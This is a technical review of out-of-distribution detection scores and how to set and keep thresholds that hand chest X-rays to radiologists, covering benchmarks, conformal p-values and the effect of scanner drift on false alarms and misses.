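Papers disagree on whether an OOD detector should flag known classes whose appearance has changed. *COOkeD* (2025) explicitly aims to detect new classes and treats changes in lighting, style or quality as familiar, since the classifier ought to cope with them. *ClusterMine* (2025) likewise describes the ideal detector as sensitive to new classes and robust to changes in appearance. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that detectors should flag changed appearance too, because it can make a network's output unreliable. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) counts collections of sketches and artistic renditions of known classes as unfamiliar, while other researchers use the same two collections as familiar inputs. A score that reacts strongly to drawing style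 could therefore perform very well in one paper and very poorly in another.

Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, make a more practical argument for shift detection in medicine. Medical training data are often scarce or inaccessible for privacy reasons, so it may be hard to build a model that copes with a new scanner. Flagging the new scanner's images may then do more good than trying to improve the model. They also note that a change in appearance can be enormous. A CT scan of a patient with Alzheimer's disease has the same label as an MRI scan of that patient, but nobody should rely on a model trained on MRI scans to read it. Their benchmark therefore puts the CT scans in the unfamiliar group.

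Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, add that a change in image statistics can indicate a system failure, regardless of which model receives the images. They object that failure detection ties the decision to one model, so two models may reject quite different images from the same dataset. That is a drawback for someone who maintains scanners, but it seems closer to an advantage for a handoff. If only the weaker of two models misreads a film, the film needs a radiologist only when the hospital uses that model.

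When a film arrives, nobody knows whether the model has read it correctly. A change in appearance is at best indirect evidence of an error, and its usefulness depends on how much the change reduces the model's accuracy.

### Separating new classes from new appearances

In many older tests, the new-class images came from a different source than the training images, so they differed in appearance as well as in class. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to separate the two differences. Their known classes came from ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They took 31,807 images in 637 new classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K, so that all the images would have been collected the same way. They removed categories that overlap with known ones, as "frozen dessert" does with "ice cream", and spent about 20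 hours choosing classes by hand to avoid pairs like violin and viola, which look nearly identical in photographs.

They then computed nine scores on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. They used four collections of familiar images: ordinary ImageNet photographs, and three that change the appearance of known classes (corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and sketches). The table shows how well five of the scores separate new classes from each familiar collection, as average AUROC in percent.

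| Score | Ordinary | Corrupted | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 79.8 | 55.5 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Energy | 79.9 | 51.5 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| ViM | 79.8 | 46.4 | 35.9 | 31.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8 | 43.6 | 37.8 | 30.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 59.3 | 39.7 | 36.9 | 26.3 |

An AUROC below 50% means the score tends to rank the two groups backwards. The Mahalanobis score rates a random sketch of a known class as more unfamiliar than a random photograph of a new class about 69% of the time. A threshold low enough to flag most of the photographs of new classes would usually flag an even larger share of the sketches.

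The Mahalanobis score was already 15 points behind softmax confidence on ordinary photographs, so its lower scores on altered images are weak evidence that distance scores are more sensitive to appearance. It drops 21 points from ordinary to corrupted images, while softmax confidence drops 24. Energy and ViM allow a fairer comparison because they match softmax confidence almost exactly on ordinary photographs. On sketches, energy is 6.5 points below softmax confidence and ViM is 14.6 points below, which is good evidence that both are more sensitive to appearance.

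Yang and colleagues also checked whether the renditions were farther from the training images than the new classes were. They divided each collection into 100 subsets and measured the distances with a network not trained on ImageNet. At similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct (which caps unusually large features) still separated renditions from ordinary photographs more easily than they separated new classes.

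Another test used networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing from data, so their scores shouldn't distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and the AUROC should be about 50%. It was about 50% for the new classes, but blurry images scored as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. Some of the scores' sensitivity to appearance may therefore come from the structure of the network and the score rather than from training.

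Yang and colleagues give the example of an ostrich photograph that the network identified with nearly 100% confidence. On all four scores tested, it ranked as more familiar than 99% of the new-class images. When they zoomed in, the network still identified an ostrich, with 98% confidence, but the photograph ranked as more familiar than 95.3% of the new-class images on softmax confidence, 83.7% on energy, 61.6% on ViM and 61.4% on ReAct. If a developer set each threshold to catch 80% of the new-class images, ViM and ReAct would send the zoomed-in photograph to a person, while softmax confidence and energy would not. This is only one picture, but a new scanner with a slightly different field of view could plausibly have a similar effect on a chest X-ray.

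The study also suggests that newer scores had looked better in the past probably in part because of differences between the photographs rather than between their subjects. ViM beat softmax confidence by 4.3 points on OpenImage-O, a collection of new classes from another source, but its lead disappeared on the more carefully matched images.

### Softmax confidence and the model's own mistakes

Yang and colleagues then repeated the comparisons for failure detection, counting every misclassified image as one to flag. Softmax confidence beat the other scores in every comparison. Its AUROC was 80.8% on corrupted images and new classes together, against 57.1% for the Mahalanobis score. The figures were 76.8% and 51.0% with sketches.

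The same softmax score gets 55.5% or 80.8% on the same images, depending on the aim. The network must have misclassified many of the corrupted images that count as false alarms in new-class detection. Zhang and colleagues' network classified 76.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 54.4% of a larger set that included corrupted, restyled and newly collected images. Their argument that a blurry dog is still a dog is less reassuring if the network misclassifies it.

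New-class detection and failure detection can conflict even when familiar inputs don't change in appearance. On ordinary photographs and new classes, the maximum-logit score beat softmax confidence by 0.7 points in new-class detection but lost by 2.8 points in failure detection, although both tasks count new-class images as inputs to flag. Yang and colleagues found that the two scores ranked the new-class images almost identically, but the maximum logit made misread familiar images look more familiar. This separates those images better from the new classes, which improves the AUROC for new-class detection, but a hospital using the score would accept more of the films that its model gets wrong.

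Later work supports the distinction. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) reports that methods optimised for OOD detection generally do worse at failure detection. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on convolutional networks and vision transformers. Scores based on softmax probabilities were best at catching errors on familiar images for both architectures.

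### Newer benchmarks and encoders

The case for using softmax confidence to detect new classes has weakened. Zhang and colleagues use full-spectrum evaluation, which adds images with changed appearance to the familiar group. On new classes that are hard to tell from the known ones, the AUROC of softmax confidence fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other scores also lost more than ten points. Training on varied, distorted copies of the images helped. With one such method, AugMix, softmax confidence reached 63.1%, while SHE, a score that uses stored training features, reached 69.7%, the best result in the comparison. So relying on training features doesn't always make a score less robust.

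Normalising the feature vectors, which removes differences in their length, has also improved the Mahalanobis score. On ImageNet, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the normalised version was the best score in 34% of their comparisons, more often than any other, while the original was best in 6%. They conclude that the original failed because of the geometry of the features, not because it used distance. On smaller image collections, normalisation usually improved the score but seldom made it one of the best.

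Unlike those comparisons, *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests familiar classes whose appearance has changed. It corrupts the images of familiar and new classes alike, as if a hospital's ordinary films and tumour films both came from the new machine. The table shows the average AUROC before and after corruption.

| Network and familiar classes | Softmax | Mahalanobis | Normalised Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
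|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet (convolutional), ImageNet | 86.9 → 72.8 | 80.6 → 26.3 | 90.5 → 62.0 | 75.9 → 37.8 |
| WideResNet (convolutional), CIFAR-100 | 75.3 → 61.6 | 70.0 → 59.2 | 75.5 → 63.3 | 81.2 → 65.4 |
| ViT-Tiny (transformer), CIFAR-100 | 79.8 → 57.0 | 35.6 → 32.4 | 87.1 → 66.3 | 79.6 → 56.8 |
| Swin-T (transformer), CIFAR-100 | 84.3 → 63.4 | 41.1 → 33.1 | 91.5 → 69.8 | 88.5 → 64.9 |

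In the first row, the original Mahalanobis score usually ranks corrupted familiar images as more unfamiliar than new-class images with the same corruption. Lee, Yang and colleagues suggest that statistics stored from the training data no longer match the incoming images. Distance-based scoring does much better in the other rows. On both transformers, the normalised Mahalanobis score beats softmax confidence before and after corruption, by six to nine points after it. A developer who chose softmax confidence because of the 2023 results could be making the wrong choice for a newer network. However, all these corruptions are at the highest of five severity levels, and most scanner changes are presumably milder.

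Encoders trained on very large image collections start with much higher scores than encoders trained on ImageNet alone, according to *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). In its tests with new classes, nearest-neighbour distance on the features of DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled images, had an average AUROC of 96.8%. According to *ClusterMine*, it is unclear how robust recent progress is with CLIP, an encoder that learned from images and their captions. In the corruption tests, which only partly answer this, a softmax-style score for CLIP fell from 96.4% to 81.4%, and a version with learned text prompts fell from 97.1% to 84.2%. After corruption, both did better than softmax confidence on the older networks, but their loss of 13 to 15 points was about the same as RegNet's.

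The results above offer little guidance on which score a hospital should use. Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 scores on microscope slides, surgical video and brain scans, and found that rankings from everyday photographs did not carry over. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that feature-based scores lead on that benchmark. In a medical benchmark by Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, however, no score beat softmax confidence across all sources of failure. These results may not conflict, because the first benchmark measures how well a score detects a shift, while the second measures how well it detects the model's failures.

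### Two measurements of something else

Li and colleagues object to the whole comparison because they think neither kind of score measures whether an input came from a different distribution. Softmax confidence measures uncertainty about the label, which can be high for familiar inputs, such as the many ImageNet photographs that contain objects from several classes. They found that output-based scores separated these photographs from new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. Label uncertainty can also be low for unfamiliar inputs. A network trained to distinguish cars from trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Across 14 larger image models and three collections of new classes, a softmax threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate had an average miss rate of 66.5%. A language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another also missed about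 96% of the sentence pairs from a collection based on image captions.

Distance scores have a different problem, because a classifier learns only the features that help it tell its own classes apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%. Similarly, a model trained to distinguish pneumonia from fluid on chest images might have no feature that responds to a small tumour.

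To measure how much of the error comes from such missing information, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that sees the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. No real hospital could train one in advance, because it requires examples of the unfamiliar inputs. They also computed the Mahalanobis score on only those combinations of features that worked best for a given unfamiliar collection, which again requires knowing the answer. The shortfall of the ordinary score from a perfect AUROC then splits into three parts:

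**1 − AUROC(all features) = [1 − AUROC(oracle)] + [AUROC(oracle) − AUROC(best features)] + [AUROC(best features) − AUROC(all features)]**

The ordinary score's error has three parts: error from indistinguishable features, error from irrelevant features, and a remainder. Suppose the ordinary score reaches 70%, the best features 82% and the oracle 90%. Of the 30 points of error, 10 come from indistinguishable features (100 − 90), 12 come from irrelevant features (82 − 70), and 8 are the remainder (90 − 82).

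In the experiments, choosing the best features raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average. For the transformers, this accounted for nearly all of the gap between the ordinary score and the oracle. But features selected to detect the ImageNet-OOD classes made the score worse at detecting textures and a collection of plants and animals. Tuning a distance score on one kind of unfamiliar film could therefore make it worse at detecting another. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, indistinguishable features accounted for more than five points of error.

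Li and colleagues call that part of the error irreducible, which is a bit strong. Their oracle separates the groups only with a flat boundary, and a curved one might do better. It also uses only the features just before the last layer, and earlier layers may preserve details that the network later discards. Still, a score computed without examples of the unfamiliar inputs seems unlikely to routinely beat a classifier trained on them.

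### Whether the handoff needs to know

A hospital can accept nearly all of this and still use softmax confidence if the handoff is meant to catch the model's mistakes. For that purpose, it needs to measure uncertainty about the label and doesn't need to know which distribution a film came from. The failure-detection results suggest that softmax confidence measures this uncertainty better than the alternatives do, at least on convolutional networks.

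This reply is weaker for confident mistakes. When the model labels a tumour film "normal" with 99% confidence, that is an error under either aim, and softmax confidence misses it. All the misses counted in the 66.5% average miss rate are errors of this kind, because none of those images belongs to a known class. A hospital that mostly worries about ordinary misreadings has good reason to prefer softmax confidence, while one that worries about rare diseases outside the model's classes has a reason to add a distance score, if it has tested the score on its own network and films.

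Li and colleagues also point out that the better a network copes with a change in appearance, the less useful its predictions are for detecting that change. Developers design networks and vary their training images so that predictions stay the same when a picture is shifted or slightly noisy. Conversely, in their experiment, training a network to be uncertain about unrelated images, as in the fine-tuned version of energy, improved the detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy on familiar classes with a changed appearance by more than 10%.

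### What happens when the equipment changes

If the model still reads the changed films correctly, a score that is very sensitive to appearance will raise more false alarms at a fixed threshold. Suppose the scores of familiar films follow a bell curve and the threshold gives a 5% false-alarm rate. If a new scanner raises all these scores by a fifth of a standard deviation, the rate becomes 7.4%. If it raises them by a full standard deviation, the rate becomes 26%. With 9,900 familiar films a day, false alarms would rise from 495 to about 735 in the first case and 2,570 in the second.

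AUROC doesn't change when every film's score rises by the same amount, so a score could do well in the corruption tests above and still hand radiologists more films than they can review after an equipment change. Some of the extra handoffs would be useful if the model had become less accurate on the new films, but almost all would be wasted if it were just as accurate as before. The scores could also fall, as they did for noisy images in the untrained networks. Radiologists would then receive fewer films, and more films with tumours could go unreviewed.

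## The case for setting one threshold and keeping it

There are good reasons to leave the threshold alone even when a new scanner shifts the scores, and they apply to every score described so far.

### What a fixed threshold offers

Outsiders can check a fixed threshold. Suppose the system accepts a tumour film in March and the patient asks why in November. If the threshold has always been 0.7, an engineer can run the film through the stored model, find a score of 0.66 and explain that the film was accepted because it scored below the threshold. With a threshold that changes every night, the engineer also needs that night's value and the films that determined it. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security filter for language models, applies one operating point to every dataset and publishes it so that others can audit it. A hospital could log a moving threshold, so this advantage is partly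 a matter of record-keeping, but the log would not show that anyone had tested the system at that night's value.

A validation study estimates the miss rate and false-alarm rate at one threshold. If software later changes that threshold, nobody has measured the rates at the new one, and regulators may restrict such changes to a validated device. Researchers often freeze thresholds for a similar reason. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) tries 99 thresholds on validation data, picks the best and locks it before any test, so that the choice can't inflate the results. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), which describes a system that decides when an AI agent should ask a person before acting, does the same with a threshold of 0.65. Its main conclusions held on both familiar and unfamiliar test data.

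The films being screened also can't shift a fixed threshold. Suppose the hospital adjusted its threshold each night to keep handoffs at 575 a day. In the outbreak from the first section, the old threshold would produce 725 handoffs, so the software would raise it. The system would then miss more unfamiliar films just as they became more common. Similarly, if a slowly failing X-ray tube raises the scores, a threshold based on recent films will rise with them, while under a fixed threshold the radiologists will receive more and more films.

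A single fixed threshold can also be nearly as accurate as a more complex monitor. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on language models solving mathematics problems. An external model scored each step, and the fixed-threshold monitor raised an alarm when a score crossed the threshold. It was broadly competitive with monitors that learn a separate statistical model for every step, and it caught wrong solutions earlier, after about half the steps. The choice of score mattered more than the choice of monitor. With about 30% false alarms, the monitors caught over 90% of one model's wrong solutions using the external model's scores, but only around half using the model's own word probabilities. The calibration and test data came from the same distribution, so these experiments don't show how well the fixed threshold would work after drift.

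### The 95% rule and other ways to choose

The most common rule is to set the threshold so that it accepts 95% of the calibration inputs. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* used this rule in 2017 to compare detectors, but there is no reason specific to chest X-rays to choose the resulting 5% false-alarm rate. *Gate AI* uses 1% because operators report that users ignore or bypass the filter above roughly that rate.

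The 95% rule is attractive mainly because it requires only familiar inputs. The opposite rule in *OOD-RL-Bench*, which catches 95% of anomalies, would require a representative collection of unfamiliar inputs.

A compromise is to set the threshold using one unfamiliar dataset as a stand-in for the rest. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tried this with two detectors trained on CIFAR-10. ODIN adjusts softmax confidence, and SNGP changes the network so that it better preserves distances between inputs. The researchers used CIFAR-100 as the stand-in and chose the threshold at which the false-alarm rate equaled the miss rate on that dataset. The table compares the results with those of the 95% rule.

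| Detector and threshold | False-alarm rate | Misses, varied photographs | Misses, scenes | Misses, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN, 95% rule | 5.0% | 4.3% | 11.4% | 50.9% |
| ODIN, stand-in | 19.6% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 17.0% |
| SNGP, 95% rule | 5.0% | 14.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| SNGP, stand-in | 16.2% | 3.2% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The stand-in threshold greatly reduces misses but triples or quadruples false alarms. For the hospital network, a false-alarm rate of 19.6% would mean 1,940 unnecessary handoffs a day. Either threshold is defensible, but only the 95% rule lets the hospital choose its false-alarm rate directly.

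Familiar inputs that the model misclassifies can also stand in for unfamiliar ones when setting a threshold. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, chose the threshold that best separated correctly classified validation images from misclassified ones. Compared with a threshold tuned on real unfamiliar images, this raised the average of the false-alarm and miss rates by 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points. In all their tests, the chosen threshold flagged images more readily than the best threshold did. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025) uses much the same approach to monitor industrial welding. The approach seems especially suitable for failure detection, where misclassified images are among the inputs to be caught.

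### A threshold with a stated false-alarm rate

Many thresholds come from intuition or from looking at a plot. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, object that whoever sets such a threshold can't say how often it will flag normal inputs by mistake. The conformal p-value answers this question. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse it in detail. With n calibration films and higher scores meaning less familiar, it is

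**p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)**

The system flags a film when p is at or below the target false-alarm rate. With 999 calibration films and a target of 5%, it flags a film if at most 49 calibration scores equal or exceed the film's score, since (1 + 49)/1,000 = 0.05. This is the same as setting a fixed threshold at the 50th-highest calibration score and handing off any film that scores above it.

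If a new film of a familiar kind is exchangeable with the 999 calibration films, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in their joint ranking. The system flags the film if it ranks in the top 50, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%, or slightly less if scores can tie. This works for softmax confidence, Mahalanobis distance or any other score, and the scores don't need to follow a bell curve. The developer needs to hold the calibration films back from training, because a model may score films it was trained on differently from new ones.

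Adding one to the numerator and denominator matters most when the calibration set is small. With ten films, p cannot fall below 1/11, or about 9%, so a system with a 5% target would never flag anything. A 5% target requires at least 19 calibration films, and a 1% target requires at least 99.

### The luck of the calibration set

The 5% figure is an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. The hospital has only one, and if that set happens to contain unusually few high-scoring films, the threshold will be too low. Bates and colleagues use a known result to quantify this error. If no scores tie and the films are independent, the actual false-alarm rate follows a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is the target rate times (n + 1), rounded down. The figures below are for a 5% target, with daily false alarms based on 9,900 familiar films.

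| Calibration films | Standard deviation of the false-alarm rate | Daily false alarms, average ± one standard deviation | Chance that the rate exceeds 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 2.2 points | 495 ± 215 | 28% |
| 999 | 0.7 points | 495 ± 68 | 8% |
| 9,999 | 0.2 points | 495 ± 22 | under 0.1% |

A fixed threshold repeats this error every day, so the error does not average out over time. A hospital that plans to keep its threshold for years therefore has an especially strong reason to collect a large calibration set. Low targets need even more films, because the relative error is roughly proportional to 1/√(n × target). Bates and colleagues note that with 1,600 calibration points and a 1% target, the actual rate could quite possibly exceed 1.5%.

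In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) checked the formula on real images. They divided about 530,000 pictures of house numbers into 53 calibration sets of 10,000, used each set to choose a threshold with a target false-alarm rate of 10%, and measured the actual rate on the remaining pictures. The 53 rates varied almost exactly as the beta distribution predicts. They argue that anyone certifying a detector should prefer estimates that are conservative with high probability, even if they are less precise.

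A hospital can get such a guarantee by using a stricter threshold. To be 90% sure that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, it would flag a film only if at most 40 of the 999 calibration scores, instead of 49, are at least as high as the film's. This lowers the average false-alarm rate to 4.1%. With 99 calibration films, the limit falls from four to one and the average rate falls to 2%, so the system would probably miss many more unfamiliar films. Schirmer and colleagues tested both kinds of guarantee and found that the stricter one caught fewer wrong solutions.

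The 40-film rule assumes that the hospital chose its target before looking at the scores. In practice, people often plot the calibration scores and pick a threshold that looks reasonable. For such cases, Bates and colleagues give a somewhat looser upper bound on the false-alarm rate, which holds for every threshold at once with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In one of their examples, with 1,000 calibration points, an ordinary p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038.

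### What the guarantee leaves out

All of these guarantees require exchangeability, which a new scanner can break on its first day. Weighted versions of the p-value can correct for some covariate shifts, but they need information about the new inputs. The bounds for a single calibration set also require the films to be independent, and repeat films of the same patient violate that assumption even without drift. A thousand films from 200 patients contain less information than a thousand films from 1,000 patients, so the table above would be too optimistic for them.

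The guarantee also doesn't limit misses. A system that never hands anything off has a false-alarm rate of zero, so it meets any false-alarm target. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) show in *Beyond Validity* that detectors with the same AUROC can differ by tens of percentage points in the share of anomalies they find, because success depends on how well they detect anomalies at very low false-alarm rates. Different calibration sets of the same size can produce equally large differences.

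Their analysis concerns the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of unwarranted handoffs instead of the false-alarm rate. That is appealing for a hospital where only 14% of handoffs are warranted, but the cutoff depends on the other films in the batch. Suppose the system judges ten films at a time and the hospital wants at most 10% of handoffs to be unwarranted. The procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.01 × k, then flags the k films with the smallest p-values. On Monday, one film has a p-value of 0.02 and the others are all above 0.3. The system accepts that film because flagging just one requires a p-value of 0.01 or less. On Tuesday, an identical film arrives with another whose p-value is 0.005. The limit for two films is 0.02, so the system hands off both.

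Treating the two films differently is reasonable, because the second unusual film makes it more plausible that something is wrong that day. But a radiologist might struggle to explain the difference to Monday's patient. A fixed threshold would treat both films the same way, although it couldn't guarantee that any given share of handoffs is warranted.

### Choosing a threshold for unknown threats

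Dang and colleagues ran the main experiment on how to choose a threshold before knowing what will go wrong. They built 24 monitors to detect failures, using three image collections, two networks and four scores, including softmax confidence, energy and Mahalanobis distance. They tested each monitor against nine threats: three collections of new classes, three changes in appearance (brightness, pixelation and blur) and three kinds of deliberate attack.

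For each monitor and threat, the study tuned the threshold on four sets: familiar images only, familiar images plus the threat to be tested, familiar images plus the other eight threats, and familiar images plus all nine threats. It then tested every threshold on separate familiar images and separate examples of the threat. This made 24 × 9 × 4 = 864 runs.

At first they chose the threshold with the highest F1, a common measure that combines the share of wrong answers caught (recall) with the share of handoffs that were really wrong answers (precision):

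**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

In 116 of the 864 runs, the resulting threshold rejected every test image. This can happen when the tuning set contains mostly wrong answers. If 80% of the answers are wrong, a monitor that catches 80% of the wrong answers and hands off 20% of the right ones has a precision of 94% and an F1 of 0.86. A monitor that hands off everything is useless, but it has a higher F1 of 0.89, because its precision is 80% and its recall is 100%.

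Dang and colleagues tried two remedies. The first balances the tuning set by repeating examples from the smaller group. The second replaces F1 with the g-mean, the square root of the product of recall and the share of right answers accepted. In the example above, the g-mean is 0.8 for the sensible monitor and zero for the one that hands off everything.

Knowing the coming threat helped most. Adding the eight other threats to familiar images helped with balanced F1 but hurt with the g-mean. When the researchers compared the better version of each, familiar images alone did better on the g-mean and about equally well on F1. Adding generic threats also hurt when the tuning set already contained the right one. The table shows results for Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-10, where the threat is an attack that slightly alters each image. The researchers selected this example because its results differed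 especially widely.

| Tuning set | Wrong answers accepted (g-mean) | Right answers handed off (g-mean) | Wrong answers accepted (balanced F1) | Right answers handed off (balanced F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar only | 9% | 32% | 3% | 45% |
| Familiar and coming threat | 12% | 29% | 9% | 32% |
| Familiar and other threats | 39% | 16% | 6% | 35% |

All six cases use the same score, which has an AUROC of 84.8%, and differ only in the threshold. The share of wrong answers accepted ranges from 3% to 39%.

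The g-mean thresholds also did better than the 95% rule on F1 and the g-mean itself, while the 95% rule handed off fewer right answers. The 95% rule could still suit the hospital, because the g-mean weighs both kinds of error equally, however rare the wrong answers are. When only a few films in a hundred need a radiologist, handing off 32% of the rest would be hard to justify.

Dang and colleagues conclude that monitors can't be expected to work as well against unforeseen threats as in tests that assume knowledge of the threat. This limits fixed thresholds, but it also limits moving ones until there is some information about the new threat. They also point out that developers who had examples of the threat would normally train the model on them. It is probably better to plan for specific, likely problems. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) recommends identifying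 threats through a safety analysis and testing the monitor against each one. For the hospital, failed exposures and misrouted knee films would be sensible threats to test, while a large collection of unrelated pictures could do more harm than good.

Similar problems arise before anyone chooses a threshold, because many scores have their own parameters to tune. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that which unfamiliar data they used for tuning could change which detector looked best. For a detector with seven parameters, trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on handwritten digits, the AUROC was 52% after tuning on random noise and 77% after tuning on deliberately altered images. Even for the nearest-neighbour score, whose only parameter is the number of neighbours, changing the tuning data moved the AUROC from 64% to 86%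 on pictures of plants and animals in one ImageNet test.

Their alternative uses only the training data. They remove some classes, retrain the network and tune the detector to recognise the removed classes as unfamiliar. They repeat this with different classes and average the results. In the digits example, the AUROC reached 79%. The method helped most with detectors that have several parameters, but it requires training many extra networks. It would be less convincing for the hospital's model, which has only three classes to remove. With any method, freezing the threshold is of little use unless the score's parameters stay fixed too.

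### How much room a threshold has

A fixed threshold is safer if small changes in the scores change few handoff decisions, which AUROC doesn't measure. Suppose detector A gives every familiar film a score of 0.1 and every unfamiliar film 0.9, while detector B gives them 0.49 and 0.51. Both have an AUROC of 100%, and a threshold of 0.5 makes no errors with either. If a software update then adds 0.05 to every score, A still makes no errors, but B hands off every film.

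Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose a measure that distinguishes them, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). They plot the false-alarm rate and the miss rate against every threshold from 0 to 1, then average the areas under the two curves:

**AUTC = (area under false-alarm curve + area under miss curve) / 2**

A lower AUTC is better. A perfect detector, which scores all familiar inputs 0 and all unfamiliar ones 1, has an AUTC of 0, and a detector that can't separate them at all has an AUTC of 0.5. Detector A gets 0.1 and detector B gets 0.49.

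The areas have a simple meaning. The area under the false-alarm curve equals the average score of familiar inputs, and the area under the miss curve equals one minus the average score of unfamiliar inputs. AUTC is therefore

**AUTC = (1 + average familiar score − average unfamiliar score) / 2**

AUTC measures only the gap between the two groups' averages and ignores how far the groups overlap, so it can be misleading on its own. On the varied photographs in the ODIN and SNGP comparison, SNGP has the better (lower) AUTC, 26% against 34%, but at a 5% false-alarm rate it misses 14.1% of them, while ODIN misses 4.3%. AUTC did seem to indicate how sensitive each detector was to the choice of threshold. For both detectors, switching from the 95% rule to the stand-in threshold changed the miss rate most on the collection with the highest AUTC.

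AUTC also depends on the scale of the scores. Energy and Mahalanobis distance don't naturally lie between 0 and 1, so someone has to rescale them. A rescaling that turned 0.49 into 0.1 and 0.51 into 0.9 would give detector B the same AUTC as A without making it less sensitive to a change in the films. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling affects AUTC and recommend also reporting error rates at a fixed threshold. They leave open whether better separation makes detection more robust in use.

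Developers can also check how much small changes to the threshold matter. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Anomaly Detection in Real-World Cloud Telemetry* (2026) reports a threshold of 0.9973 in a region where small adjustments barely affect overall performance, although much lower thresholds produce many more false alarms. *Gate AI* recalculates the threshold for each data source at the same target false-alarm rate and reports how much the results vary. A hospital network could do this for each of its scanners. A common threshold of 0.70 is probably fine if the scanners need 0.68, 0.70 and 0.71, but if they need 0.55, 0.70 and 0.85, it gives them very different false-alarm rates even before any drift.

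## New scanners, sensors and software: what they do to a fixed threshold

Suppose that at validation the OOD scores of familiar films follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.645 then hands off 5% of them. If new equipment changes the mean to m and the standard deviation to s, and the curve keeps its shape, the rate becomes

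**false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ((1.645 − m) / s)**

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If every score rises by half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate goes from 5% to 12.6%. If every score falls by the same amount, it drops to 1.6%. If the mean stays put but the spread grows by 30%, it becomes 10.3%. Stricter thresholds suffer more in relative terms. With a 1% target, the half-deviation rise multiplies false alarms by 3.4, compared with 2.5 for the 5% target.

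Each change also affects the scores of unfamiliar films. We assume that, before any change, these scores follow a bell curve of the same width, centred at 2.487 so that the threshold catches 80% of unfamiliar films, as in the hospital example. The table applies each change to both groups, with 9,900 familiar and 100 unfamiliar films a day.

| Change in the scores | False-alarm rate | Unfamiliar films missed | Handoffs per day | Warranted share |
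|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 20 | 575 | 14% |
| Half a deviation higher | 12.6% | 9 | 1,339 | 6.8% |
| 30% wider | 10.3% | 26 | 1,092 | 6.8% |
| Half a deviation lower | 1.6% | 37 | 221 | 29% |
| Half a deviation lower and 30% wider | 4.9% | 40 | 550 | 11% |

The downward shift is more dangerous than the upward one because it seems like an improvement. Radiologists would complain about the upward shift within days, because their workload more than doubles. After the downward shift, they receive 60% fewer films and a larger share of those films deserve their attention, but the system misses almost twice as many unfamiliar films. The last row is worse still. The two changes nearly cancel out for familiar films, so the workload barely changes even though the number of misses doubles.

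### A threshold that flags too little

The best measurements of such shifts on real equipment come from breast-cancer screening, but they are of disease scores, which estimate how likely an image is to show cancer, rather than OOD scores.

In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial model on 22,673 mammograms from three makes of machine in a Swiss screening programme. The model scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. The researchers compared a single threshold of 23 with a separate threshold for each machine. The table also gives the number of cancers that radiologists found at screening but the model would not have flagged.

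| Machine | Median score | Flagged at 23 | Cancers missed at 23 | Own threshold | Flagged at own threshold | Cancers missed at own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 10 | 23.5% | 2 of 62 | 37 | 12.9% | 4 of 62 |
| GE | 8 | 22.7% | 2 of 20 | 30 | 17.2% | 2 of 20 |
| Philips | 3 | 5.0% | 12 of 33 | 16 | 8.4% | 8 of 33 |

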